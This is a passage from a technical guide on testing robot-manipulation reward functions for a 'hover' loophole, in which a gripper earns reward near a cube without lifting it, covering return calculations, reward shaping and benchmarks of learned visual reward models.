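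Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) faced the same shortage of failures in *RoboReward*, where they trained a model to grade whole episodes from 1 to 5. They cut successful videos short at early, middle and late points and kept the original instruction. The images are all real, but a clip that ends just before the grasp shows a robot still attempting the task, not one that has stopped trying. The clip is also shorter than a full episode, so a reward might distinguish it from a success by length alone.

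The other method keeps the video and changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". GPT-5 mini, a language model that also accepts images, first describes the video and outlines a different kind of failure for each grade from 1 to 4. A smaller language model, Qwen3, then writes one command per grade. GPT-5 mini checks the set, and the pipeline starts again if the grades are inconsistent.

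Changing the instruction paired with a video is an efficient way to test for wrong-object failures. An engineer can record a real lift of a red cube with a blue one beside it, then score the same video under the instruction to lift the blue cube. Because the video shows a competent lift, a learned reward can't identify the failure from the images alone. It can still do so from the wording alone if the generated instructions sound different from the ones used in training or ask for something implausible. The method can't test a hand-written reward that ignores the instruction, and it can't produce a different motion, such as a hover, from a recording of a lift.

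Generated labels also need checking. For their test set, Lee and colleagues had one person review each example and discarded any whose grade the video did not justify. The reviewer also saw GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting the grade, which may have made them more likely to agree. With a small set of probes, the reviewer can easily choose a label before seeing the proposed one.

Failures from real policies are the most realistic, and some are already shortcuts. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a robot told to put a toy monkey on a towel ended the episode holding it above the towel. But the engineer can't choose which failure occurs, and several things often go wrong at once.

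A single failure can also be bad luck. Krishnan and colleagues replayed failed grasps with the same object in the same pose and collected 600 cases that kept failing during training. Three trained policies then tried each case twice, without execution noise. They succeeded on all six attempts in 120 cases and at most once in only 153. The original recording still shows a failure, but repeating its starting conditions may not produce another, so the engineer has to check and label every new recording.

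For the hover, the best starting point is a script with a little added movement, because the tester can set the gap and the duration. Changing the instruction is a good way to produce wrong-object cases. If the initial policy already hovers, recordings of it doing so are worth adding because they show how this robot hovers without a script.

### Controls for the hover

The following four controls should start from the same cube position as the hover and use the same camera, instruction and episode length.

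| Control | How to produce it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Continue the hover script: descend, close, lift and hold | The score that the hover must stay well below |
| Honest partial attempt | Close the fingers slightly off target, push the cube and try again | A typical failure from early training |
| Slipped grasp | Lift the cube with a weak grip so that it falls | A check on whether credit outlasts the lift |
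| Idle run | Leave the arm in its starting position | The score for doing nothing |

In the slipped grasp, the cube has to stay up long enough for the reward to register the lift. A model that receives eight frames from an episode can miss a half-second lift, and then the control looks like an ordinary failed attempt.

Equal episode lengths matter because many learned rewards rise with time. Liang and colleagues include two deliberately useless evaluators in their benchmark, one that reports only elapsed time and one that always predicts progress. An engineer can run a similar check by replacing the reward with elapsed time. If the successful recordings run longer than the hovers, this replacement gives them higher scores and passes the test, even though it uses no images.

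### Why single frames are not enough

In nearly every successful grasp, the open gripper is at some point 2 cm from the cube. A frame from that moment can look exactly like a frame from the hover, so a reward can correctly give both the same score. The behaviours differ in what happens next, so the engineer has to compare whole trajectories.

Some models also need the whole trajectory to produce a meaningful score. Schroeder and colleagues' model receives the first frame, several recent frames and its own previous estimate of progress. Scoring a single frame would test it on an input it never gets during training.

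The comparison should use the return, calculated as training will calculate it. Schroeder and colleagues use the estimated level of progress as the reward at every step, apart from scaling and clipping. Suppose such a model puts a hover at 40 percent progress for 16 steps. Suppose it also scores a real lift that takes eight steps, with progress rising evenly to 100 percent, after which the episode ends. Without discounting, and leaving out the approach to the hover, the returns are

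$$G_{\text{hover}} = 16 \times 0.4 = 6.4, \qquad G_{\text{lift}} = \frac{1+2+\cdots+8}{8} = 4.5$$

The hover earns more reward even though each progress estimate is plausible. If the episode continues for another 12 steps with the cube in the air, the lift earns 16.5, far more than the hover. A test that compared only the final frames would rank the lift higher in both cases and miss the problem. Comparing final scores is right when training uses only a final score, as it did for Luo and colleagues.

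### Setting the order and the margin

The engineer should decide in advance which behaviours must outscore which. Success has to outscore every failure, and the hover should not outscore the honest partial attempt, or training could favour the hover. The hover may outscore the idle run under a dense reward, but all the failures should score the same under a completion-only reward.

Raw differences are hard to interpret because every reward has its own scale. It helps to express the hover's return as a fraction of the distance from idle to success:

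$$h = \frac{G_{\text{hover}} - G_{\text{idle}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{idle}}}$$

A hover earns no more than an idle arm when $h = 0$ and as much as a real lift when $h = 1$. If a real lift does not earn clearly more than an idle arm, the fraction is meaningless and the reward has a more basic fault.

Liang and colleagues count a failed execution as false credit if its final score reaches the median for completed executions of the same task, which corresponds roughly to $h \geq 1$. A probe should have a stricter rule because a robot can discover hovering much earlier than lifting. A reasonable criterion is that $h$ stays below 0.5 in every trial and the hover's average return does not exceed that of the honest partial attempt. The 0.5 is a judgement, but the margin should at least exceed the variation from scoring the same recording several times.

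The criterion also works for coarse grades. On the scale Lee and colleagues use, 1 means the final state shows no change relevant to the goal, 2 means a small but insufficient change, and 5 means complete success. A hover leaves the cube where it was, so it should get a 1, or perhaps a 2 if the arm's position counts. If idling gets a 1 and success gets a 5, a grade of 3 for the hover gives $h = 0.5$, and the reward fails the test.

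An engineer who chooses the margin after seeing the scores can nearly always find one that the reward passes. Krishnan and colleagues avoided a similar problem by fixing their demonstration settings before they saw any results from policies trained with demonstrations on the same objects. The rules for discarding a probe's trials should also be set before anyone sees the scores. Whoever decides whether a gripper touched the cube and spoiled a trial should use the state log, without knowing the score.

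### How many trials to run

Suppose the engineer runs 60 independent hovers and none of them earns false credit under the chosen criterion. The true rate could still be above zero. If each hover has a probability $p$ of earning false credit, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

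If none of 60 trials gives false credit, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit on the false-credit rate is 4.9 percent. With ten trials, the number that Schroeder and colleagues typically used to evaluate a policy on a real robot, the limit would be 26 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent takes about 300 trials without false credit.

These figures assume independent trials. Ten cube positions filmed by six cameras make 60 recordings, but if the score depends mainly on the position, they provide little more information than ten trials. Scoring one recording 60 times tests only whether the score is repeatable. To account for dependence between trials, Krishnan and colleagues pooled repeated attempts and treated each object as one unit in their statistics. For the hover, each unit should have its own starting position, approach and seed. The camera should also vary between units if it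 will vary in training.

Sixty trials are practical on a real arm. Schroeder and colleagues' system performed about 1,500 actions an hour in episodes of 20 actions, or 75 episodes an hour. At that rate, recording 60 hovers takes 48 minutes, and adding the four controls from every starting position brings the total to four hours. Scoring can take longer than recording. Their model took about a second per frame and GPT-5 took about nine, so scoring the 1,200 frames of the hovers alone would take about 20 minutes with their model and about three hours with GPT-5.

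If one hover in 60 earns false credit, the upper limit rises to 7.7 percent and the reward fails the criterion. The engineer should look at that recording before running more trials. A particular gripper angle or approach may have caused the high score, and a policy could learn to repeat it during training.

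## Testing a hand-written reward

If the reward is code, an engineer can estimate how much reward a hover earns before recording one. The calculation needs only the reward per step, the episode length, the discount factor and the rule for ending an episode. Unlike a recorded score alone, it also shows which of these makes hovering worthwhile. The engineer can then use the recordings to check the arithmetic against the code that training will run.

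### When hovering earns more than grasping

Suppose that an episode lasts at most $H$ steps and that hovering earns $c$ at each of them. A successful lift earns $a$ at each of the first $K$ steps, followed by a bonus $B$, and then the episode ends. Numbering the steps from zero and summing the two series gives

$$G_{\text{hover}} = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad G_{\text{lift}} = a\,\frac{1-\gamma^{K}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^{K}B$$

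Hovering earns more than lifting whenever the bonus is smaller than

$$B^{*} = \frac{c\,(1-\gamma^{H}) - a\,(1-\gamma^{K})}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{K}}$$

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a published reward. The discount factor is 0.99 and an episode lasts up to 200 steps. At each step the reward is a closeness score, which is 0.9 for a hovering gripper and 0.1 for an idle arm. A successful arm averages 0.6 a step, because it spends time travelling and lining up, and it gets a bonus of 10 at step 60, when the episode ends. Hovering then returns about 77.9 and lifting about 32.6. The bonus contributes only 5.5 of the 32.6, since discounting has almost halved it by step 60. The bonus would have to exceed about 92.8 for lifting to return more than hovering.

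An idle arm returns 8.7, so on the scale from idle ($h=0$) to success ($h=1$) the hover scores $h = 2.9$, far above the limit of 0.5. This score is slightly too high because the calculation has the gripper in place from the first step. If the hover earned half as much for the first 20 steps, it would still return 69.7.

Most of the gap exists because success ends the episode, so the successful arm misses 140 steps of reward. If the episode continued and holding the cube in the air earned 1.0 a step, lifting would return 74.0. At 1.1 a step, lifting would return more than hovering.

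The bonus needed also depends on how the learning algorithm handles time limits. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a robot hand to move an object to a target position and orientation. When an episode reached its time limit, their learning algorithm added an estimate of the reward still to come, so the policy lost nothing by running out of time. Under that rule, the hover in the example is worth as much as one that never ends, $0.9/(1-0.99) = 90$, and the bonus needed rises to about 115.

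A bonus large enough for a quick lift can be too small for a slow one. With a bonus of 100, lifting at step 60 returns 81.9, more than hovering does. If the cube starts further away and the lift takes until step 100, it returns 74.6, less than hovering. The test should therefore include the hardest starting positions.

### Failed grasps and penalties for waiting

A robot that is still learning fails many of its grasps, whereas hovering is easy to repeat. Suppose a fraction $q$ of attempts succeed at step 60, the rest knock the cube off the table at that step, and either outcome ends the episode. The bonus must then exceed $92.8/q$, which is about 186 if half the attempts succeed and 928 if one in ten does.

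If a failed grasp leaves the cube on the table, the arm can go back to hovering and earn a return of about 64.4. With the original bonus of 10, such a failure therefore scores nearly twice as much as a successful lift.

An engineer might then subtract a fixed amount at every step to discourage waiting. Subtracting 2 puts lifting, at −57.9, above hovering, at −95.3. But sweeping the cube off the table at step 20 returns more than either, about −25.5, assuming the arm also averaged 0.6 a step before the subtraction. Chuang and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in a safety filter, a second policy that corrects the hand's movements to prevent drops. They kept its reward positive at every step because a policy trained with an unbounded negative reward may learn to fail quickly.

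### The same calculation on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues based their sanity check for self-driving cars on the same kind of calculation. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten of the reward functions in detail. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step, so the researchers got the missing details from the papers' authors. The comparison in which seven of nine rewards gave the crash a higher score than the parked car left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training.

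The two rewards that passed failed a stricter test. Given a safe option $B$ and a gamble that ends in either a good result $C$ or a bad result $A$, the test finds the success probability $p$ at which the reward treats the safe option and the gamble as equal:

$$G(\tau_B) = p\,G(\tau_C) + (1-p)\,G(\tau_A)$$

For the car, $B$ is staying parked, $C$ is arriving and $A$ is crashing. Knox and colleagues converted $p$ into a distance driven per collision. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old before it preferred driving to staying parked. Even the most cautious would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

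For the gripper, the safe option is hovering, and the gamble is a grasp that may knock the cube off the table. With a bonus of 200, a clean lift returns 136.6 and hovering returns 77.9, so the reward would pass a test that compared only those two. But the break-even success rate $p$ is 0.46, so an arm that succeeds in fewer than 46 percent of its attempts would earn more by hovering.

A large collision penalty may teach a poor driver never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that the reward should describe the task, however good or bad the current policy is. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper weight during training. An engineer who adds a penalty for dropping the cube faces the same choice.

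They saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and their findings don't show that the cars learned to crash. The teams may have already adjusted their rewards to remove any such behaviour. For subtler loopholes, they suggest changing a trajectory just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions. A script that hovers and the same script continued into a lift form such a pair.

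### Why experienced designers miss the problem

Designers tend to judge a reward one moment at a time, but training adds up the rewards from every moment. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then gave 30 people, from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher, an hour to train a simulated animal on a small grid. The goal was to keep the animal from being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. Food was in one corner and water in another. The animal could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty.

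Each participant wrote a reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers calculated the best policy under those numbers and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the real goal. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

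One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for each step on which the animal was hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever. A gripper that hovers near the cube is a very similar case. The animal must quench its thirst before it can eat, just as the gripper must be near the cube before it can grasp it. Both rewards give credit for the preparation at every step, so the main task may never be worth starting.

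Most participants (83 percent) ranked the four states by how good they seemed, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up. One participant explained aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the animal at the water, yet chose a reward that gave 0.5 for that state and failed when the food and water were in opposite corners. The study covers one toy task and one hour of work, so the failure rates may not carry over to robot labs.

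The same work found that a reward can suit one training setup and fail in another. Booth and colleagues compared training on the same reward with two discount factors. The average score on the real goal, added up over training, was between about 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, but only between about 5,000 and 20,000 with 0.99. The gripper's return also depends on the discount factor. To make lifting worthwhile, the bonus would have to exceed 144 without discounting and about 1,675 at 0.9, because a reward at step 60 is then worth almost nothing at the start. A reward that has passed the probe therefore needs another test if the discount factor changes.

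### Three repairs, with the probe run again

A larger bonus could repair the reward, but the size needed depends on the slowest lift and the lowest success rate that the robot will have. The three repairs below instead change how the arm earns reward along the way. The table shows the results of each repair for the same behaviours, with the original bonus of 10. In the honest partial attempt, the arm keeps missing the cube and averages a closeness of 0.6 over all 200 steps.

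| Behaviour | Original: closeness at every step | Change in closeness | Potential-based shaping | Lifting reward only after a grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 8.7 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Honest partial attempt | 52.0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 5.2 |
| Hover | 77.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 7.8 |
| Successful lift | 32.6 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 18.4 |

### Rewarding the change in distance

The first repair rewards the change in closeness from one step to the next. A gripper that moves towards the cube earns reward, one that backs away loses the same amount, and one that stays still gets nothing. Without the loss for backing away, the arm could collect reward by repeatedly moving towards the cube and away again, like the bicycle that circled its goal.

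Chuang and colleagues chose to reward their robot hand mainly for changes in progress, because a robot can exploit a reward for closeness by holding the object near its target position without reaching it. If $\Phi_t$ measures progress at step $t$, the reward is a weighted sum of differences $\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$, plus some smaller terms. With their weights, bringing the object 10 cm closer to the target adds 3.0 in total, however long it takes, and dropping it subtracts 2.5.

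One of the smaller terms still rewards the hand for not moving. Each fingertip touching the object adds 0.0005 to the reward per step, or 0.2 over a full 400-step episode. That is small compared with 3.0, but finding terms like this is a good reason to run the probe on the complete reward. The finished policy reached 95.2 percent of its targets on a real hand when motion capture supplied the object's position. The ablations varied the training curricula, the policy's inputs and the safety filter, so they don't show how much this form of reward contributed to that result.

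In the illustrative example, the hover now returns 0.8 and a lift returns 6.0, which gives $h = 0.13$. The reward still fails the other half of the pass criterion, because the hover earns more than the honest partial attempt. The hovering hand ends closer to the cube, and no term in the reward subtracts what it earns for being close.

Discounting also leaves a little reward for waiting. Collecting the terms for each $\Phi_t$ gives

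$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t(\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t) = \gamma^{H-1}\Phi_H - \Phi_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi_t$$

The last sum is a reward for closeness at every step, multiplied by $1-\gamma$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the repair reduces the original fault to about one percent of its strength.

### Potential-based shaping

*Reward shaping* means adding reward to guide learning on top of the reward for the task itself. Booth and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with a way to do this without changing which policy is best. The engineer picks a function $\Phi(s)$ of the state $s$, called the potential, and adds

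$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

at every step. The only difference from the previous repair is the factor $\gamma$, which makes the discounted sum collapse. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so over an episode of $T$ steps everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

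If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The robot can't affect its starting state, so shaping adds the same constant to the return of every behaviour from that state and can't change their ranking.

With a starting potential of 0.1 and a final potential of zero, hovering, idling and the honest partial attempt all return −0.1. During the hover, the arm loses 0.009 at each step, and the last step removes the credit for being close. The lift returns $-0.1 + 5.47$, or about 5.4. The hover has $h = 0$ and earns no more than an honest attempt, so the reward passes both parts of the criterion.

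The condition on the final potential is easy to overlook. Suppose an engineer makes the potential a hundred times larger to strengthen the guidance but doesn't set it to zero at the end. An arm that gets close to the cube and knocks it off the table at step 20, with a potential of 90, gets a return of 63.6, while a lift at step 60, with a potential of 100, gets only 50.2. Setting the final potential to zero changes these returns to −10 and −4.5, so the lift correctly ranks higher. If the learning algorithm treats the time limit as an interruption, as in Chuang and colleagues' training, the engineer should keep the potential unchanged at the time limit and set it to zero only when the task itself ends. A hover that never ends still returns −0.1, because discounting shrinks its last potential towards zero.

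A similar problem arises with Chuang and colleagues' robot hand, which reaches several targets in a row within an episode. Each new target makes the distance jump, so without a correction the robot would lose reward for finishing the previous one. Chuang and colleagues reset the potentials whenever the target changes.

Shaping can't correct a faulty success bonus. If the success check accepts a tipped cube, the arm gets the full bonus for tipping it, whatever potential is used for shaping. Shaping also doesn't ensure that a robot will learn to grasp, because the best policy may still be hard to find. For example, a potential based only on the gripper's distance from the cube gives no guidance once the gripper is beside it.

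Designers often shape rewards without this protection. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 driving publications included shaping. They studied eight of those 13 in detail, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

### Rewarding the lift only after a grasp

The third repair makes later rewards conditional on earlier steps. In the example, the engineer could cut the closeness reward to a tenth of its size and give up to 0.9 a step for lifting, but only while the grasp passes the stable-grasp test. If the successful arm grasps the cube at step 40 and finishes at step 60, its return is 18.4. The hover's return is 7.8, so $h$ is about 0.4, which is within the limit, but the hover again earns more than the genuine partial attempt.

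This repair also lets the arm earn a high return by waiting in a new position. If it grasps the cube at step 40, raises it to just below the required height and holds it there, it gets a return of about 50.1, far more than the successful lift. Testing only the original hover would miss this. Each condition added to a reward needs its own probe, a behaviour that meets the condition and then makes no further progress.

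In *GOTT*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a condition of this kind to train robot hands with several fingers. Their reward encourages the hand to approach the object, touch it with the thumb and an opposing finger, lift it and keep it stable. The lifting term applies only after contact. Opposing contact is weaker evidence than a stable grasp, so a suitable probe would touch the object on both sides and tip it without carrying its weight.

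Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Support2Sim*, divided the task more finely. They trained a simulated arm on four tasks, such as putting a banana on a box, with a reward that increases from stage to stage:

| Stage | Score before penalties |
|---|---|
| Approach | 0 to 1.2 |
| Alignment | about 1.8 to 3.85 |
| Grasp | 4 to 5 |
| Lift | 5 to 5.9 |
| Transport over the goal | 6 to 7 |
| Release | 7 to 8 |
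| Success | 10 |

The arm gets credit for closing its gripper only when the gripper is near the grasp point and the object is between its fingers, so closing it beside the object earns nothing extra. It gets credit for transport only once the object has cleared the goal surface. After the training software divides each score by 10, an arm that stays aligned without grasping earns at most 0.385 a step, while one that has finished the task earns 1.0. Over episodes of equal length, finishing reasonably early scores much higher than hovering.

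The trained arms still didn't complete any of the tasks. Chopra and colleagues trained on each task for about three million steps. With the staged reward, the arm learned to reach all four objects, but in three of the tasks it stopped before grasping. In the fourth, it lifted the banana in 119 of 128 test episodes but never completed the placement. With a completion-only reward, the arm didn't learn to reach any of the objects.

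One possible reason is that a fumble loses more reward per step than a good grasp gains. Going from the best alignment score to the best grasp score adds 0.115 a step, while falling back to the best approach score loses 0.265. If a good grasp and a fumble affect the reward for equally many steps, an attempt is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than about 70 percent of the time. The threshold would be lower for an arm that had learned what to do after grasping, because a good grasp would then lead to the later stages' rewards. Three million steps may also have been too few, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

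The engineer can combine the last two repairs by using the staged score as the potential. Waiting at any stage then returns the same as idling, and the arm still gets credit as soon as it moves up a stage. Chuang and colleagues do something similar, but without the factor $\gamma$. Their robot hand gets credit for steadying the object only while the object is in the right position and orientation, and loses that credit if the object slips out of that pose.

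After each fix to the reward, the engineer can rescore the same recordings in seconds if they include every quantity the new reward uses. Rescoring is especially useful when a language model writes the reward code, as in Sun and colleagues' system, because each revision may change several terms at once.

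## Testing a learned visual reward

An engineer can't calculate a learned visual reward from a formula, so they have to feed the model recordings and look at the scores. The scores depend on which frames the model gets, which camera they come from, and what prompt it is given, so these settings are part of the test.

### Testing an order instead of a number

Learned rewards measure different things. Robometer outputs progress at each frame, a probability of success, and a preference between two executions. RoboReward grades a whole episode. Robo-Dopamine compares two moments and returns a change between −1 and 1, and RynnValue estimates how many seconds remain until the task is done.

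| Output | What the reward has to get right |
|---|---|
| Probability of success | Clearly lower at the end of the hover than at the end of the lift |
| Progress at each step | A lower return for the hover, added up as training will add it |
| Grade for the episode | A lower grade for the hover, not a tie |
| Preference between two executions | The lift preferred, whichever video comes first |
| Change between two moments | No gain building up while the gripper waits |
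| Time remaining | No countdown while the gripper waits |

A hover has no correct score on any of these scales. Nobody can say whether it is 20 or 40 percent progress, but everyone can agree that it should score below a real lift. Liang and colleagues' contrast suites likewise specify an order for each pair of videos, not a target value. If a video doesn't show the outcome, the right response is to decline to judge.

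The scale from idle ($h=0$) to success ($h=1$) still works, even for preferences. A preference model commonly gives each execution a utility $u$ and turns the difference between two utilities into a probability:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}, \qquad u_A-u_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.99 that the lift is preferred to an idle arm and 0.9 that it is preferred to the hover. The lift's utility is then 4.6 above the idle arm's and 2.2 above the hover's, so $h = (4.6-2.2)/4.6 = 0.52$. This is just above the limit of 0.5, so the reward fails despite the 0.9 probability that the lift is preferred to the hover.

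Grades can hide a difference of this kind. If a model puts 60 percent of its probability on grade 1 and 40 percent on grade 5, its most likely grade for the hover is 1, which looks like a perfect test result. Its average grade is 2.6, which gives $h = 0.4$ if idling gets a 1 and success a 5. The engineer should test whichever number training will use.

Some software also rescales the output. TOPReward scores a video by the probability of a particular answer token, and Liang and colleagues ran it with its values stretched between a minimum and a maximum. If the software does this separately for each episode, the best moment of every episode gets the top score, even when the robot only hovers.

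A pass applies only to the output that the engineer tested. For example, Robometer's success probability might rank the lift above the hover even if its progress estimate does not.

### Frames, prompt and camera

Liang and colleagues gave Robometer eight evenly spaced frames from each video and SOLE-R1 one frame per second. In a 20-second recording, eight frames are about 2.9 seconds apart, so a one-second lift has about a two-in-three chance of falling entirely between two frames. The engineer should therefore test the reward with the same frame sampling that training will use, even if the model would do better with another setting.

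Liang and colleagues measured the effect of such settings with a direction test. At each one-second step where the state of the task changed, they checked whether the model's score moved in the same direction. Precision ($P$) is the share of predicted falls that were real, and recall ($R$) is the share of real falls that the model predicted. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, and Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for rises and falls.

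The query format made a large difference. In a *pair query*, the model sees two neighbouring frames and chooses the one closer to success. In a *sequence query*, it sees all the frames in order and scores each one. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose vision-language model (one that accepts images and text), detected 36 percent of the falls with pair queries, but only a third of its predicted falls were real. With sequence queries it detected 24 percent, and 74 percent of its predictions were real. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Macro-F1 of 0.62 with pair queries, 0.56 with sequence queries, and 0.53 when the frames were shuffled.

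Pair queries are risky for a hover, because hardly anything changes between one frame and the next. The pair prompt in these tests allowed only two answers, +1 for closer and −1 for further away. If the model answers +1 with probability $p$ and training adds up the answers, $n$ comparisons give an expected total of

$$n\,(2p-1)$$

The benchmark does not directly measure $p$ for a hover. The closest evidence comes from 22 videos in which the camera showed none of the task. Six of the seven general-purpose models still answered +1 in 55 to 99 percent of the comparisons. At those rates, a hover with 20 comparisons would receive 2 to 19.6 of 20 possible points while the cube stayed on the table. With sequence queries, the same models' scores stayed nearly constant on these videos.

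The reward also depends on the wording of the prompt. Liang and colleagues instruct the general-purpose models not to treat elapsed time as evidence of progress, and in the sequence prompt they add that motion alone does not establish completion. An engineer who tests with these warnings and then trains with a shorter prompt is training on a reward that has not been tested.

A poor camera view can lower the score of a success as well as raise the score of a failure. In one recording, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 with the front camera, which showed every step, but 0.04 with the wrist camera, which did not show the placement. A hover could easily outscore a success that the camera hides. If the hover outscores the lift, the engineer should therefore check whether the hover scored too high or the lift too low.

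Macro-F1 fell for 24 of 26 evaluators when the view was changed so that it no longer showed the decisive evidence. None of them could report that a view showed too little. Extra cameras helped models with a separate input for each camera. For example, all four versions of Robo-Dopamine gained between 0.07 and 0.10 in Macro-F1. But swapping which camera came first changed the predicted direction more often than rerunning the same input did, so the probe has to assign cameras to inputs exactly as training will.

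### Ranking executions and following the task

These measurements come from *RRM-Bench-1K*, the benchmark that Liang and colleagues built around their contrast suites. It has 1,117 videos of real robots carrying out 52 tasks under learned policies, including the failures that occurred. Some videos show the same execution from another camera or pair it with a narrower instruction, so there are fewer than 1,117 independent executions. The researchers tested 27 existing evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and one model that returns probabilities over fixed answers.

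The best evaluators were good at ranking finished executions. In 28 tasks, the robot completed more of the task in some executions than in others. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete execution in 85 percent of these tasks, compared with 44 percent for a random choice. When Liang and colleagues kept only the 10 percent of all executions that Robometer scored highest, all of them were full successes. In a random selection, 47 percent would have been full successes.

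The false-credit figures come from 34 failed executions in which the robot either moved without effect or broke a constraint, such as by using a wrong destination. The bar is again the median final score of completed executions. The table compares these figures with the direction test.

| Evaluator | Failures given false credit | Falls caught | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% | 47% | 17% |
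| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequence queries | 6% | 24% | 74% |
| Robometer | 9% | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% | 27% | 28% |
| TOPReward | 56% | 50% | 11% |
| VLAC-8B | 72% | 29% | 12% |

The median is a demanding threshold because about half of the successes don't exceed it. A score unrelated to the outcome would therefore give false credit to about half the failures. VLAC-Cut and TOPReward did no better than that, and VLAC-8B did worse. At the other end, Flora-Rewarder gave false credit to one failure out of 34, or 3 percent. If the 34 failures are independent, its true rate could be as high as 13 percent at 95 percent confidence.

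Following the task step by step was much harder. About 10 percent of the steps in the direction test were falls, and TOPReward's predictions of a fall were right barely more often than chance. Among the specialised models with one camera, VLAC-Cut had the best F1 score for falls, but it gave false credit to half the failures. By contrast, 93 percent of the executions that RoboReward ranked in the top tenth were full successes, but it caught only 4 percent of the falls. Its score has five grades and stayed the same at 73 percent of the steps.

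Detection also depended on the type of failure. With sequence queries, the general-purpose models caught 12 to 39 percent of the falls that followed a dropped object or a failed release, but at most 6 percent of those that followed placement in the wrong destination. In one video, the robot releases a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's progress estimate rises to 100 percent. A drop is recognisable as a setback from the images alone, but recognising a wrong basket requires comparing the images with the instruction.

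For grasp-and-lift, the relevant column depends on how training will use the model. If the reward is one score at the end of the episode, the model needs to rank finished executions well. If the robot is rewarded for progress at every step, the model also has to lower its score when the robot drops the cube. The slipped-grasp control is useful because it tests this directly and the benchmark has little evidence on it. Only 66 of the benchmark's 1,702 falls involve losing something the robot had achieved, and they come from seven executions. Robometer caught 55 percent of those losses, VLAC-Cut 15 percent and RoboReward none.

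A good benchmark result is a reason to try a model, but it can't replace the probe. Robometer gave false credit to only 9 percent of the failures in the benchmark, yet in the drawer task of Luo and colleagues, its average score for opening the wrong drawer was almost the same as for success.

### Why a clock gets a perfect score

Developers often report a different measure, *value-order correlation*, which is the correlation between a model's scores and elapsed time, averaged over successful executions. The idea is that a robot that succeeds gets closer to its goal as time passes, so a good progress score should rise.

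Liang and colleagues included an elapsed-time control in their benchmark, and it got a correlation of 1.000, higher than any real evaluator. But the control gives every episode the same final score, so by their definition it would give every failure false credit.

An accurate reward can do badly on the same measure. Take a perfect success detector that returns 0 until the cube is up and 1 from then on. If the cube is up for the last fraction $a$ of the episode, the correlation with time is

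$$\sqrt{3a(1-a)}$$

A detector that makes no mistakes scores 0.87 if the lift comes halfway through and 0.52 if it comes in the last tenth. Both scores are lower than that of a reward that simply rises with elapsed time.

The direction test has a similar weakness. Since 90.2 percent of the steps are rises, the control that always predicts progress has an F1 score of $2 \times 0.902/1.902 = 0.95$ for rises and 0 for falls. Its Macro-F1 is therefore 0.47, which is higher than that of nine of the 18 specialised models that Liang and colleagues scored with a single camera. The scores for falls are more informative than the Macro-F1 for this reason.

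Many real models behave partly like the clock. The researchers picked out 131 executions in which the robot lost progress or never finished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in most of these executions. This happened in 75 percent of the executions for Robometer and 39 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol.

A hover is a good way to check whether the reward rises with elapsed time alone, because nothing else changes during it. The engineer can record one long hover, cut it at 5, 10 and 20 seconds, and score the three clips. The final scores should be about the same. If they rise with clip length, a policy could get more reward by waiting.

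### A toy above a towel

The best documented hover under a learned visual reward comes from RoboReward's own evaluation. Lee and colleagues gave 22 models 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot and asked each for a grade from 1 to 5. They measured the average distance from the correct grade,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat{r}_i - r_i|$$

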